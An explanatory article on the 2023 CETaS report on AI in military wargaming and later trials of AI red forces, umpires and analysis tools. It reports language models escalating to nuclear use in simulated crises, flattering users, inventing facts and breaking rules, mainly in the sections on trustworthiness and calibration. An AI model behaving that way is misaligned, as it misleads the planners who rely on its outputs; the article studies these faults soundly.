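# The 2023 CETaS report on artificial intelligence in defence wargaming

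## What the report is and how it gathered its evidence

*Artificial Intelligence in Wargaming* is a report of about 60 pages by Anna Knack and Rosamund Powell on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in military wargames. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published it in June 2023. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence (MOD), funded the report, as Ellison and Shepherd (2025) note in *Might wargaming be another instance where “Anything you can do, AI can do better”?* Knack came to CETaS from RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and had already done research for both the MOD and Dstl, according to the *Speaker and Chair biographies* for the 2023 Connections UK conference on professional wargaming.

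Knack and Powell examine which parts of a wargame could usefully be done or assisted by AI, and what obstacles there are. They review progress to date, discuss promising applications, then turn to technical, policy and ethical difficulties, and end with four recommendations.

### Wargames and the people in them

A wargame is a model of conflict in which human players' decisions shape events, and those events shape the players' next decisions. NATO's official definition covers any simulation of a military operation that follows set rules and procedures, and doesn't mention players. The Ministry of Defence found that wording inadequate, and its *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) adopted a definition based on the players' decisions. Ellison and Shepherd, following the American wargaming expert Peter Perla, also specify that the players must be human. A contest between two computer programs would therefore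 be a war game by NATO's definition but a simulation by Perla's, though possibly a very useful one. Anyone who proposes using an AI system as a player should say whether they want a wargame in Perla's sense or a simulation.

A game starts with a sponsor, the senior officer or official who wants help with a problem. A designer builds the game. The players sit in groups called cells, with blue for one's own side, red for the adversary, and other colours for civilians, criminals or aid agencies if the problem involves them. A controller keeps play moving, and analysts plan what data to collect and later interpret it.

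Wargames also need adjudication, which means deciding what happens as a result of the players' moves. In its handbook, the MOD distinguishes four kinds. In free adjudication, umpires rely on professional judgement. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules and data determine every result, and a computer can do the whole job. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire starts from the rules but can change or overrule the result. In consensual adjudication, the players and umpires agree on what would happen.

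Games also differ in purpose. People play an analytical wargame to answer a question and a training wargame to get practice. Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College advised in 1966 that a game should aim mainly at one or the other, but the two can overlap. The Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit did both between 1942 and 1945. Its staff played out night attacks on convoys, with the escort players looking through a screen that limited their view to what a captain at sea would know. They correctly concluded that U-boats were slipping in among the merchant ships instead of attacking from outside the convoy. The unit also ran courses for officers about to go on escort duty.

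The distinction matters a good deal for AI. A computer opponent that plays a little strangely may still challenge trainees, which may be all the trainer wants, but in an analytical game its strange play affects the findings.

### A short invented game

Suppose an army headquarters wants to know whether a brigade can hold a river with two bridges for three days if it keeps its drones in reserve. This example is invented, but the steps are ordinary.

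The first step is *design*. The designer draws the map, writes the scenario and sets each turn to six hours, so three days take twelve turns. Under the combat table, an attacker with twice the defender's strength captures a bridge by rolling a five or a six on one die, a one-in-three chance. The analysts decide to record every order and the player's reason for it.

Someone also has to handle the logistics of finding eight suitable officers who are free on the same two days, booking a room cleared for secret material, printing the maps and getting the software running on an approved network.

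*Execution* is when the game is played. Blue splits its battalions evenly between the bridges. Red can see only what its scouts would have seen. It makes a show of force in the north, then attacks in the south on turn three at two-to-one odds. The red player rolls a five, which wins red the bridge according to the table. The umpire, working semi-rigidly, lets the result stand but rules that blue's engineers have damaged the roadway, so red's tanks will need an extra turn to cross. Blue must now decide whether to commit the drones. It waits two turns and has lost the river by turn six.

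*Analysis* means working out what to tell the sponsor. "The plan fails" would be a poor answer, because red's attack had one chance in three, and if everyone gave the same orders again, blue would keep the bridge more often than not. The blue commander's reason for holding the drones back may be more interesting: the commander still expected the real attack to come in the north. The MOD acknowledges in its handbook that wargames are neither reproducible nor predictive. One run can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable, and firmer conclusions take several games, perhaps with different players. A game also yields only the data that somebody planned to collect. In the Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub's later *Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, the need for relevant data drives the design of the game.

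Knack and Powell sort their long list of AI techniques under these same four headings: design, execution, analysis and logistics. In the river game, an AI system might draft the scenario, match up the officers' diaries, play red, work out the combat results, or transcribe and sort the players' discussions. These jobs carry very different risks. A scheduling mistake wastes a morning, but if the system plays red badly, the headquarters may get the wrong answer without knowing it.

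AI is a loose term. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) uses it for a family of general-purpose technologies that let machines perform tasks that would normally need human or biological intelligence. Two of these technologies matter most here.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, with a score as its reward. By 2019, programs trained this way had beaten professional players of the board game Go and the video game StarCraft II. Such a program could play the river game against itself a million times, collecting points for each bridge, but only after someone had turned every rule into code, including rulings like the one the umpire improvised about the damaged roadway.

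A large language model is an AI system trained on text to read and write ordinary language. It could read the scenario and write orders for red, the adversary side, with far less preparation. Those orders could be fluent and still differ from the ones a real adversary would give.

### Why the Ministry of Defence wanted the study

The MOD had been trying to revive wargaming for some years. In his foreword to the 2017 handbook, the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff wrote that the British military had once been good at wargaming but had largely lost the habit. He said the remaining activity was ad hoc and uncoordinated, with too few practitioners to meet demand, and he wanted to restore wargaming "as part of our DNA". The shortage of skilled people is an obvious reason to be interested in automation, though the foreword is about rebuilding skills and culture.

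Dstl had a more direct interest because it runs wargames itself. Its Defence Wargaming Centre designs, delivers and analyses manual, computerised and mixed wargames for customers ranging from the frontline forces to the Cabinet Office. The centre also hosts research into wargaming methods and tools, according to Dstl's *Defence Wargaming Centre* page of April 2023. Dstl, which paid for the CETaS report, was therefore likely to be one of the report's main users.

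The other push came from AI policy. In the Defence AI Strategy of June 2022, the MOD undertook to adopt AI "at pace and scale" and to develop human-machine teaming, in which people and AI systems each do part of a task. In the section on threats, the MOD says that adversaries want AI for many military purposes, including "operational analysis and wargaming". The strategy also describes a trial from May 2021, in which soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade used a machine-learning tool to process data on terrain and surroundings during an exercise. The MOD reported, without giving figures, that the tool saved significant planning time and that its results were at least as good as the human team's. Planning an operation is different from wargaming one, but the two are closely related, because staffs routinely wargame a possible plan, known as a course of action, before they settle on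 it.

Dstl had also bought research on the subject before CETaS reported. According to Dstl's *Serapis Tasking Form* for "AI Enhanced Wargaming", the firm Newman & Spurr Consultancy was to carry out a literature review between 1 February and 25 March 2022, at a price of £138,923 before VAT. This separate, narrower study was part of a project on hostile activity short of open war, such as information campaigns, where it is often hard to work out who is acting and what they want. Dstl thought that games with hidden opponents, such as Saboteur, Werewolf and poker, might help. The firm was to review such games, ask how AI might be applied to them, and point out where current AI fell short.

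In the form, Dstl said the job would not cover how AI systems might play wargames whose rules change during play or whose sides are very unequal, because related work was "already underway". Knack and Powell were joining an existing line of research, and their customer already knew some of the difficulties.

The timing suited the wargamers as well. Ben Wallace, then Defence Secretary, had started an initiative to embed wargaming throughout the MOD, as Connections UK (2023) recorded in its account of that year's conference. In the month the report came out, Captain Eugene Morgan of the Royal Navy presented the plans for a central wargaming hub. Morgan (2023), in *Enhancing UK Defence Wargaming Capability*, listed 19 capabilities that the finished hub should have, from a rapid wargaming service for senior leaders to a shared store of data, tools and scenarios. AI is not among them. The hub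 was to be about people, skills and careers. (It now handles education and training, while Dstl's centre concentrates on analytical games, as an instructor at the Defence Academy told Cyber and Specialist Operations Command in *Wargaming wisdom* (2024).)

In mid-2023 the Ministry of Defence was trying both to revive wargaming and to adopt AI, but its plans for wargaming hardly covered AI. Knack and Powell wrote for readers in both fields, so their glossary has separate parts for wargaming and AI terms.

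### What kind of evidence it rests on

The report is a review in which Knack and Powell present case studies of AI-enabled wargaming, look for further opportunities in uses of AI outside defence, and compile the long list of techniques mentioned above. Ellison and Shepherd describe the sources as open reports of unclassified projects, many of which set AI-enhanced adversaries against people or against one another.

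The long list of techniques fills about thirteen pages and the chapter that picks out promising applications fills five, which gives some idea of where the effort went. Deciding which techniques are promising takes more judgement than cataloguing them, which is largely a matter of diligence, so for that chapter the reader depends on the authors' sense of what matters in a wargame.

A review of this kind can establish that something is possible, even if practitioners are sceptical, by citing a published account of it, such as a program that plays a simplified wargame competently. It can also show which stages of a wargame have attracted many projects or few, and collect objections that recur in different places.

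The report is much weaker on whether a tool would improve a British analytical wargame. Testing that would mean running the same game several times with and without the tool, using different players, and comparing the results. It would also require a measure of what makes one wargame better than another. No agreed measure existed, and the report's last recommendation is for research into how wargames produce knowledge and how players make decisions. The subtitle, "An evidence-based assessment of AI applications", is fair if it refers to a survey of the available evidence, but the study did not test anything.

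Relying on unclassified material leaves two gaps in the evidence. Ellison and Shepherd think it likely that many similar projects are under way "behind closed doors or at higher classifications", and a public report cannot show whether those have gone better or worse. People also write up their successes more readily than failures such as abandoned prototypes, so the published record probably makes the technology look better than it is.

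Expert opinion can fill some of the gaps in the evidence, but unevenly. Professional wargamers can reliably say how long it takes to get software approved for a secret network, and whether senior officers will accept a machine umpire. They have been no better than anyone else at predicting what AI will be able to do in two years, and in the spring of 2023 even AI specialists were struggling to keep up with the field.

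OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought large language models to the general public, in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. The CETaS report appeared three months later. Dstl was interested in the new models too. According to Connections UK, Lewis Griffin, a computer scientist at University College London, had written it a report on language models and influence by September 2023. But research takes time to plan, run and publish, and a review can only survey finished work, so Knack and Powell were bound to find far more completed work on game-playing programs than on language models in wargames. They sorted techniques by stage of the game rather than by type of AI, which gave the framework a better chance of lasting than its individual entries.

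## Case studies and trials: which uses of AI are ready

In their chapter on promising applications, Knack and Powell also sort the uses of AI by risk, separating "narrow and specialised" uses from "high-risk, high-reward" uses in running a game and analysing its data. Automatic transcription of speech is a typical narrow use, and deciding who wins a battle is a high-risk one. This division is the closest they come to judging what was ready in 2023, and several later trials provide evidence on it.

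### Two classes of use

The division draws on expert interviews and a workshop as well as published documents. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (Black and Darken, 2024) lists both among the methods of the CETaS study, alongside the literature review and case studies. The workshop brought together specialists in defence and in game-playing AI. Professional wargame designers, modellers and AI experts from outside defence contributed to the list of possible uses.

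The report has four pages of case studies on AI-enabled wargaming and five on uses of AI outside defence. Knack and Powell looked outside defence for tools that a wargaming team could adopt without a research programme, such as speech transcription software, which already existed for civilian customers.

The long list of techniques covers game execution most and logistics least. *Wargame* (Kleiner, 2023), a set of lecture notes for students of political science and security, briefly summarises which uses are safe and which are risky. The safe uses are repetitive tasks, such as writing background material and producing visuals when designing a game, or transcribing and sorting the players' discussions for analysis. Automatic translation is also safe and would ease the logistics of a multinational game. The risky uses include playing the red team and managing the game. Black and Darken add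 adjudication and generating courses of action. Kleiner also notes that AI does better at the tactical and operational levels than at the strategic one.

Narrow uses are safer mainly because somebody can check the output. An analyst who doubts a transcript can play the recording. When an AI chooses the red commander's next move, there is no correct answer to check it against, and by the time anyone doubts the move, the other players have already responded to it. A commentary in Defense One (2025) makes the same point about large language models, arguing that using them to run variations of a game or brainstorm materials for a new one is fairly sound on a familiar topic "because we can cross-check results". By that standard, a program might be safe in a game about escorting convoys but risky in one about fighting in orbit, which is less familiar.

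Kleiner considers text analysis safe, while Knack and Powell class data analysis as high-risk. Both can be right, because analysis covers different kinds of task. Finding every remark about drones in a transcript is clerical work, but explaining why the blue team lost takes judgement, and the sponsor may act on that explanation.

### Why Go and StarCraft were poor guides

Dstl had asked some years earlier whether the programs that beat experts at Go and StarCraft II could play wargames. In response, *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020) compared the games on 14 features that make a game hard to play well. It mainly covered computer wargames, so it left out much of what professional wargamers do.

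One difficulty is the number of possible moves. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points on the board. In Command: Modern Air and Naval Operations, a commercial simulation detailed enough for military use, a player may control anything from one unit to about a thousand and can send each of them almost anywhere. Goodman and colleagues estimate that there are more than ten billion possible orders at any moment and about 100,000 decisions in a game. StarCraft II comes close to both figures, so it was a much better model for wargaming than Go.

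StarCraft also hides information from players, who see only what their own units can see, so a program has to consider everywhere the enemy might be. In a wargame, a commander may also have to depend on reports from subordinates, and a unit under fire will send a rough estimate of the enemy, not a complete list. None of the popular test games had this restriction.

Scoring is another difficulty. A chess program gets its reward only at the end of a game, which makes it hard to tell which moves were good. Wargames usually offer points along the way, for holding ground or avoiding casualties, but these can mislead the program. Taking a hill may mean losing troops now but winning the battle later, so a program that loses points for every casualty may learn to avoid the hill. Goodman and colleagues warn that badly chosen points lead to implausible play.

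The most serious obstacle was probably a shortage of games to learn from. The most impressive programs had all learned from enormous numbers of games, but wargames with human players usually run only a few times, and a program can practise by itself only if somebody has built a fast simulation. Training was also expensive. Goodman and colleagues estimated that one training run of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, cost at least $250,000, and that the StarCraft II results cost several million dollars including staff. A defence laboratory could hardly spend that on every new scenario.

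They were still fairly hopeful. They recommended programs that need no training and plan ahead by running copies of the game. They also suggested giving a program ready-made tactics, such as "take cover" or "seek high ground", so it would only have to learn when to use each one.

Black and Darken later argued that superhuman play is only a first step towards showing that a planner or commander can learn anything useful from a program. More computing power wouldn't remove this difficulty.

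### A red force that taught itself

Dstl later funded a trial of the idea. Chance, Pender and colleagues describe in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool* how the engineering firm Frazer-Nash Consultancy used reinforcement learning to train red-force agents. The aim was to show commanders how an adversary might respond to their plans, according to techUK's *AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support tool* (2024).

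The first scenario ran in Command: Modern Operations, the successor to the simulation that Goodman and colleagues had examined. Blue sends two groups of tanks and a frigate to seize a stretch of coast, always by the same plan, and takes it within an hour unless red acts. At each step a red unit can move two kilometres or attack. The agent earned points for attacking and many more for winning quickly. It also earned points for "curiosity". A second neural network predicted what would happen next, and the agent earned more the further the prediction was from what actually happened, which encouraged it to try new things. An agent trained on both kinds of reward won 85% of 500 test games and outperformed agents trained on either kind alone.

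In the second scenario, red aircraft had to destroy blue's armour before it could capture two bridges. The trained agent won 91% of 200 games, compared with 27% for a plan written by a person. Training and testing took about 16 hours on a single rented cloud machine, far less than the StarCraft work took, though the problem was also far smaller.

The agent's tactics are more interesting than its win rate. Chance and colleagues replayed the games and mapped where each unit spent its time. Red's fighters gathered in the south-west, where they shot down blue aircraft sent to destroy a satellite ground station. The agent had learned that it won more often when the satellite kept supplying information. It also held its aircraft at the edge of blue's missile range until those assigned to suppress the air defences could all attack together. A blue planner could judge whether a real enemy might try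 either tactic and change the plan accordingly.

Two hundred games are enough to estimate the win rate to within about four percentage points, but only for that scenario in that simulation. The 27% comes from one human-written plan, and a better planner might have scored much higher. Red did not face a learning opponent in either scenario. The simulation behind the 91% leaves out morale, fatigue and fuel, so a plan that wins in it might be impossible to carry out. Chance and colleagues also concede that a real red commander might refuse to take the risks their agent took. By Perla's definition, this was a simulation rather than a wargame because it had no human players.

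A game-playing program can be useful even if it doesn't resemble any real enemy. In *The Next Step in Wargaming*, a master's thesis written at the Dutch research organisation TNO, van der Kruijk (2024) tried an AI player on a wargame called Take That Hill. The trial showed that a player could win by always moving forward, a flaw that a designer would much rather discover by running a program than during a session with officers. The flaw is easy to confirm by playing the game that way.

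### Asking questions of the record

Frazer-Nash also worked with Dstl on analysing the large amount of data that a computerised game produces. Dstl's *Large language models (LLMs) solve wargaming challenge*, published in July 2025, describes a six-month study of whether a language model could answer an analyst's questions about the output of Command: Modern Operations. The test material included battles that combined sea, air and land units.

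The researchers considered several techniques, including retrieval-augmented generation combined with a local model, which runs on the user's own machines. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the game's files for passages relevant to the analyst's question and gives them to the language model with the question, so that the model can answer from the record of the game instead of its training data. Frazer-Nash's *How large language models could change the game in battlefield simulation* (2025) says local models are less powerful than online ones such as ChatGPT, but they keep the data private, which is important if the scenario is secret.

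The team tested a set of possible uses in two phases and built a tool to measure how accurate and reliable the answers were. Frazer-Nash called the result "a resounding yes", while Dstl concluded more cautiously that language models can help "if used in the right way". Neither account gives an accuracy figure. The omission matters because an analyst would use a tool that is right 99% of the time quite differently from one that is right 85% of the time.

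The study covered both factual questions and explanations of results. Analysts can use the log to check a fact such as when the frigate fired its last missile. Dstl says the tool also helped them understand the main factors behind a result, but they can't confirm that kind of answer from a log. INDSR, a Taiwanese defence research institute, built a similar offline assistant from an open-source model and reported that retrieval and careful prompting made it more reliable. Unlike Dstl, INDSR also had the model propose countermeasures.

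### Language models as umpire and adversary

Two trials in November 2025 used language models during play. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, in Norway, tried them as umpires, assistants and players in a wargame called Frontlines of Rasputitsa. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases.

In the first phase, AI played the whole game without people. It produced a coherent story but didn't run the game properly, making "critical procedural failures". In the second, people played while AI helped to explain rules, interpret players' intentions and adjudicate. It explained the rules well but applied them less well. For the third phase, the designers gave the AI the rules in a structured format, and it followed them significantly better and gave significantly clearer rulings.

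The centre gives no scores and doesn't say how many games it played, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The designers got better umpiring by rewriting the rules, which any wargaming team can do. But an ordinary computer program can already apply rules that are precise enough. A language model is mostly useful for the step before that, turning a player's statement, such as "I'll hold the bridge unless they bring up tanks", into an order.

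The National Security Institute at George Mason University, in Virginia, gave ChatGPT 4.0 a more ambitious job, playing Russia in a five-turn wargame. In the scenario, described in *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026), a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchors in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries played the alliance. The model's prompt gave each Russian institution a weight, with the highest for Putin's regime, and penalised escalation. A gamemaster checked the model's moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

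The model was a difficult opponent for the attachés. When Norway tried to board the platform, it blocked the way with armed coastguard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. Some players wanted to press on, while others feared losing the public argument. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia, who reviewed the game afterwards, found this mixture of pressure and deniability realistic.

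However, they found the adversary much too reasonable. It never made a nuclear threat or did anything disproportionate. It raised the pressure step by step, sometimes regardless of what NATO had done, and the players could learn little from its stated reasons about what Russia wanted. Wolfe blames much of this on the prompt, which rewarded caution and described Russia's institutions but not how Putin behaves in a crisis. A better prompt might help, but Wolfe also suspects that language models tend to give rational, consensus-style answers because of the text they learn from.

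The model also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland favourable terms for Russian liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. It cited the 1974 convention on safety of life at sea to justify a "Scientific Safety Zone", but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for one. The gamemaster had let both errors through, which suggests that a quick human check may miss such mistakes. Models newer than ChatGPT 4.0 may well make fewer of them, but someone would still need to specify which version of Russia the model should play.

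Wolfe concludes that the model did well at forcing the sort of difficult choices a human red team would. No human red team played the same scenario, so the comparison is based on the impressions of the attachés and experts.

### What a handful of games can show

The Arctic trial was a single game, and its five turns were not independent tests because each depended on the one before. The game showed that this adversary can divide a group of attachés and get the law of the sea wrong, but not how often it would do either.

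Clean runs are especially weak evidence. An AI umpire that made a serious mistake in 63% of games would still have a one-in-twenty chance of getting through three games in a row without one. For thirty clean games, the rate of serious mistakes that gives the same chance is about 10%. Hardly anybody can assemble enough senior officers for thirty games, and Goodman and colleagues put the usual number of runs with human players in the low single figures.

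Running the game without people, as Frazer-Nash did, allows enough runs to capture unlikely events that a few games would miss or exaggerate. But it doesn't show how people would respond to the AI. Language models also complicate any repeated test, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) lists repeatability, reliability and security among the concerns about using them in wargames.

On this evidence, some uses that looked risky in 2023 have become workable, as long as a person stays in charge. A trained red force can suggest enemy plans if a suitable simulation already exists. A language model can search the record of a game and, if somebody has written out the rules carefully, explain them and help an umpire apply them. None of these uses requires staff to accept the AI's answer unchanged. In a narrow use, the US Army War College now creates scenarios for a teaching game with language models, according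 to War Room (2026), the college's online journal.

Everyday practice may lag well behind the trials. In *Where the army does not use AI*, Jan Landsiedel, a wargaming specialist in the German armed forces, told Kayser-Bril that AI plays a very small part in wargames, such as controlling individual units or analysing reports. Most wargames are still largely manual, and each is built around its own question, so converting one for a computer is expensive.

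AI is not ready to run a whole game without people, as the first NATO playtest showed. It is also not ready to play a particular government in an analytical game. ChatGPT made a lively opponent in the Arctic scenario, which could be enough for training. But a headquarters that wants to know what Russia would do needs a red player whose caution reflects how Russia behaves rather than how the prompt was written, and nobody in these trials could tell the difference without asking experts.

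## Expert judgement and argument: validity, over-trust and accountability

In the Arctic trial, outside experts had to judge whether the machine's portrayal of Russia was believable. Most wargames share this difficulty, because there are no known correct answers for a war that hasn't happened. Knack and Powell list six technical challenges, starting with the development of a valid methodology. The others are over-trust, trustworthiness, causality, contextual awareness, and sovereignty over data and AI systems. The report covers these six in about five pages and the policy and ethical challenges in another three, so the fuller arguments and most of the experiments come from other people.

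### What extra runs can and cannot fix

A game is valid to the extent that its outputs support the conclusions people draw from them. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) quotes a working group of the Military Operations Research Society, an American professional body, which described the opposite of a valid game as one that "appears valid and deceives the ...". An obviously bad game does less harm because nobody acts on its results.

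AI makes it easy to play the same game many times, but repetition corrects only one kind of error. In an invented example, an army staff tests a plan on a computer, with programs playing both sides. The plan works only if blue's drones spot the enemy's river crossing and blue's reserve then arrives in time. The adjudication model sets the chance of the first at 80% and of the second at 75%, so blue wins 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, of the games.

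The 95% margin of error on a win rate *p* from *n* runs is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If blue wins six games out of ten, the margin is about 30 percentage points. If it wins 600 out of 1,000, the margin is about 3 points, and the staff can report a win rate between 57% and 63%.

Suppose the enemy has better jammers than the modellers thought, and the drones would spot the crossing only half the time. The true win rate is then 0.5 × 0.75, or about 38%. After ten runs, the staff would have reported a range of 30% to 90%, which is nearly useless but includes the true rate. After a thousand runs, they would confidently report a narrower range that excludes it, because the formula accounts for chance variation between runs but not for an error in the assumed 80% detection rate.

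League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, compare this to weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale, where a hundred weighings give a very precise wrong answer. They are writing about language models as players, where the bias lies in the model's choices rather than in a combat table, but repetition doesn't remove the bias in either case. A thousand copies of one model share the same prejudices, while those of ten human commanders will differ and some may cancel out.

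### How precision invites over-trust

Over-trust means relying on a system's output more than its reliability justifies. To see how it could arise in the invented example, suppose the staff also have a second plan that uses no drones and wins 55% of its games, and that the model is right about that plan.

After ten runs of each plan, nobody could sensibly choose between 60% and 55%. The commander would have to ask what each plan depends on, and somebody might mention jamming. After a thousand runs of each, the five-point gap exceeds its margin of error of a little over four points. The matter seems settled, so nobody discusses jamming, and the staff picks a plan with a 38% chance over one with a 55% chance, despite having been careful with the statistics.

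Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, describe a similar process from their work at the US Naval War College. Players can ask a human umpire to explain a ruling, such as whether a carrier survives a missile salvo, and argue with the reasoning, but they tend to accept a model's ruling, a habit known as automation bias. Charts and animations make the model's ruling seem more authoritative, while its assumptions stay hidden in the code. Compton and colleagues also fear that players will try to "beat the machine" and so learn a program's quirks instead of how to fight an enemy.

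This is plausible, but it rests on the testimony of experienced practitioners, who report no experiment. People have argued about over-trust in wargames far more than they have measured it. A test would not be hard to design. Researchers could plant the same mistakes in the rulings of a human umpire and an AI umpire, then count how many the players challenge. The closest evidence so far is a single case, the Arctic game, in which a human gamemaster let two factual errors through.

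### How steady an AI umpire is

Unlike over-trust, which is a fault in the user's judgement, trustworthiness is a property of the system, and it has been measured. Epstein took 378 player actions from nine games of a policy exercise about an AI security incident. For each action, the player stated the odds of success, the adjudicator turned them into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and changed only who set the target, so any change in the result came from the adjudicator.

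When a language model started from a number in the rulebook and could adjust it, which the Ministry of Defence's handbook calls semi-rigid adjudication, asking the same model again changed 3 to 6% of the results. When the model set the number itself, which the handbook calls free adjudication, asking again changed 14 to 16%. Switching to another company's model made much less difference, adding about three percentage points to the variation between repeated runs of the same model, and nine games are too few to confirm even that. A wargaming team choosing an AI umpire should therefore probably give more thought to the adjudication procedure than to which company's model it uses.

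Totals can hide the instability. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, but the number of successes changed by only eight because 24 reversals went one way and 16 the other. An analyst who compared success rates would have thought the two methods nearly equivalent. But the course of a game depends on particular events, and one of the exercise's published findings depended on just 15 rulings. Every re-run changed how often that finding appeared. The spread of opinion within the panel did not help identify the unstable rulings, though it should have.

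Epstein used scripted players and a single scenario, so the percentages may not carry over to a military game. The experiment also measures consistency rather than correctness. A rulebook that gives the drones 80% will do so every time, even if that figure is wrong.

The wider literature describes more faults. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 unclassified studies from 2020 onwards in which AI served as a player or an adjudicator. They warn that language models tend to escalate, lose coherence over long games, behave differently after small changes to their instructions, and flatter the user. Flattery is a problem in a red team, whose job is to find fault with the plan. The review also covers an early trial in which off-the-shelf models playing a scripted analytical game reasoned poorly, invented facts and broke the rules.

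Much of the evidence for these faults comes from general tests of language models, whose results Matlin and colleagues extend to wargames. That is reasonable for a safety warning, but it gives little indication of how often a fault would spoil a game, and newer models may have fewer faults. Better evidence is hard to get because the field has no standard way to evaluate an AI player over a long game with people in it. Matlin and colleagues want more safety research because they think AI is rapidly approaching expert human ability at strategic planning and will one day surpass it.

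### Whether human games are any better

Compton and colleagues go further than warning about automation bias. They argue that a wargame explores how people decide under stress and with incomplete information, and that it is the wrong tool for anyone who wants statistical rigour. They compare criticising wargames for not being data-driven enough to criticising a historian for not using regression analysis. More computing cannot make such a game more valid, because the sponsor needed the players' reasoning and the computer adds nothing to that.

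What they recommend is milder than their title suggests. They would run simulations before a game to give umpires a table of likely results for common engagements. They would also use models to calculate which sensors can detect which ships, since that is mostly physics, and use AI to sort through the notes afterwards. They object to software that decides outcomes during play. A table can contain the same wrong 80% figure as a simulation, but the umpire can read it and overrule it.

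I would put less weight on their picture of the human umpire — *transparent* is a generous word for some of them.

 

Epstein collects several warnings about human umpires from the wargaming literature. The research organisation CNA describes the "hand wave", in which umpires lose track of their own assumptions and events break the game's rules. Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired the working group on validity, argues that umpires are the dominant players in a game because they control the reality that everyone else sees. In many games the umpires deliberate in private, so the players cannot see their reasoning or challenge it.

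In *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Dan Tadross make the fullest case against leaving wargaming as it is. They put the cost of a typical American government game at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. The best players are seldom available, and Chinese or Russian officials are even harder to recruit. Reports usually describe the scenario and the moves but give little detail about method, so nobody else can repeat the game. A 2023 study by the US Government Accountability Office also found barriers to obtaining wargame data and no standard education for wargamers.

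They propose having language models play the missing roles and write many versions of the scenario, with a record of every instruction so that others can repeat the work. Tadross works for Scale AI, an AI company with government customers, and Compton and colleagues are defending their own department against critics, so both sides have an interest in the outcome.

The complaints about human games are well supported, but the proposed remedy is less so. As evidence for artificial players, CSIS cites studies in which synthetic data matched the response patterns of various groups of people, but matching a population's responses is quite different from matching a general's decisions in a crisis. The proposal to vary the scenario is stronger, because it addresses an error that repeating the same game cannot correct. If the staff in the invented example had tried detection rates of 80%, 65% and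 50%, they would have seen blue's win rate fall from 60% to 49% to 38%, and learned that the plan depends heavily on the drones. However, someone must first doubt the assumed detection rate enough to vary it.

League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, say that AI should only have to match human play, not be perfect. Human players bring biases that no experiment can fully control, they have good and bad days, and games push them to act when a real government might wait. The standard is fair, but applying it requires comparing AI with human players, and few trials have done so.

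### Calibrating an AI player

Calibrating an AI player means comparing its behaviour with something outside the model, and a dispute over nuclear escalation shows why this matters. Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three leading language models against one another in simulated nuclear crises. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and made strategic nuclear threats in 76%.

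League and Dawson expected much the same when they ran a crisis between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. In the first version, the models held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, red was given the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the game went nuclear.

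League and Dawson's set-up differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their players chose their own goals until the third version, whereas Payne's had goals set for them. Their players could also describe any move they liked, while Payne's picked from a menu. League and Dawson suspect that the difference in goals mattered, but they played each version only a few times and admit they can't tell which difference did.

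Panda and Reddie offer another explanation. Language models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts to private discussions that never reach the training data. Panda and Reddie acknowledge that this is informed conjecture.

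The Arctic game fits League and Dawson's suspicion fairly well, since its instructions penalised escalation and the model never made a nuclear threat. But the model and the scenario were also different, so the game hardly settles the matter. League and Dawson propose a direct test that uses one scenario and one fixed version of one model, and varies the goals and the type of move separately. A few hundred runs would give about 75 for each of the four resulting versions, enough to distinguish a game that nearly always goes nuclear from one that seldom does. Until then, an analyst who sees an AI red force escalate cannot say whether the cause is the adversary's situation, the model or a line in the instructions.

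Even a clean result would only explain the model's behaviour, not show whether it is any good. To judge that, League and Dawson suggest comparing it with mathematically optimal play, historical cases and human players, but each comparison has a weakness. Real commanders don't play optimally, and human players in a game are not at war. There is no historical case of a nuclear exchange between two states, and a model may simply have memorised the cases that do exist.

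Panda and Reddie doubt that games between language models can ever serve the purpose of a wargame. They argue that these games yield data about language models, while human beings would still make the decisions in a nuclear war. League and Dawson agree about the data but expect people and AI to make future decisions together, which would make the models' behaviour worth studying as well. Ministry of Defence staff can use a game without people to learn how their own planning software behaves under pressure, but not to learn how a foreign leader would react.

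### Causality, context and control

A sponsor who hears that blue lost will want to know why. To show that a factor caused the loss, an analyst has to show that the result would have been different if that factor had been different. Computers make this easier because the analyst can replay the game with the same die rolls and change one thing, as Epstein did with the adjudicator. This isn't possible with human players, because they remember the last game.

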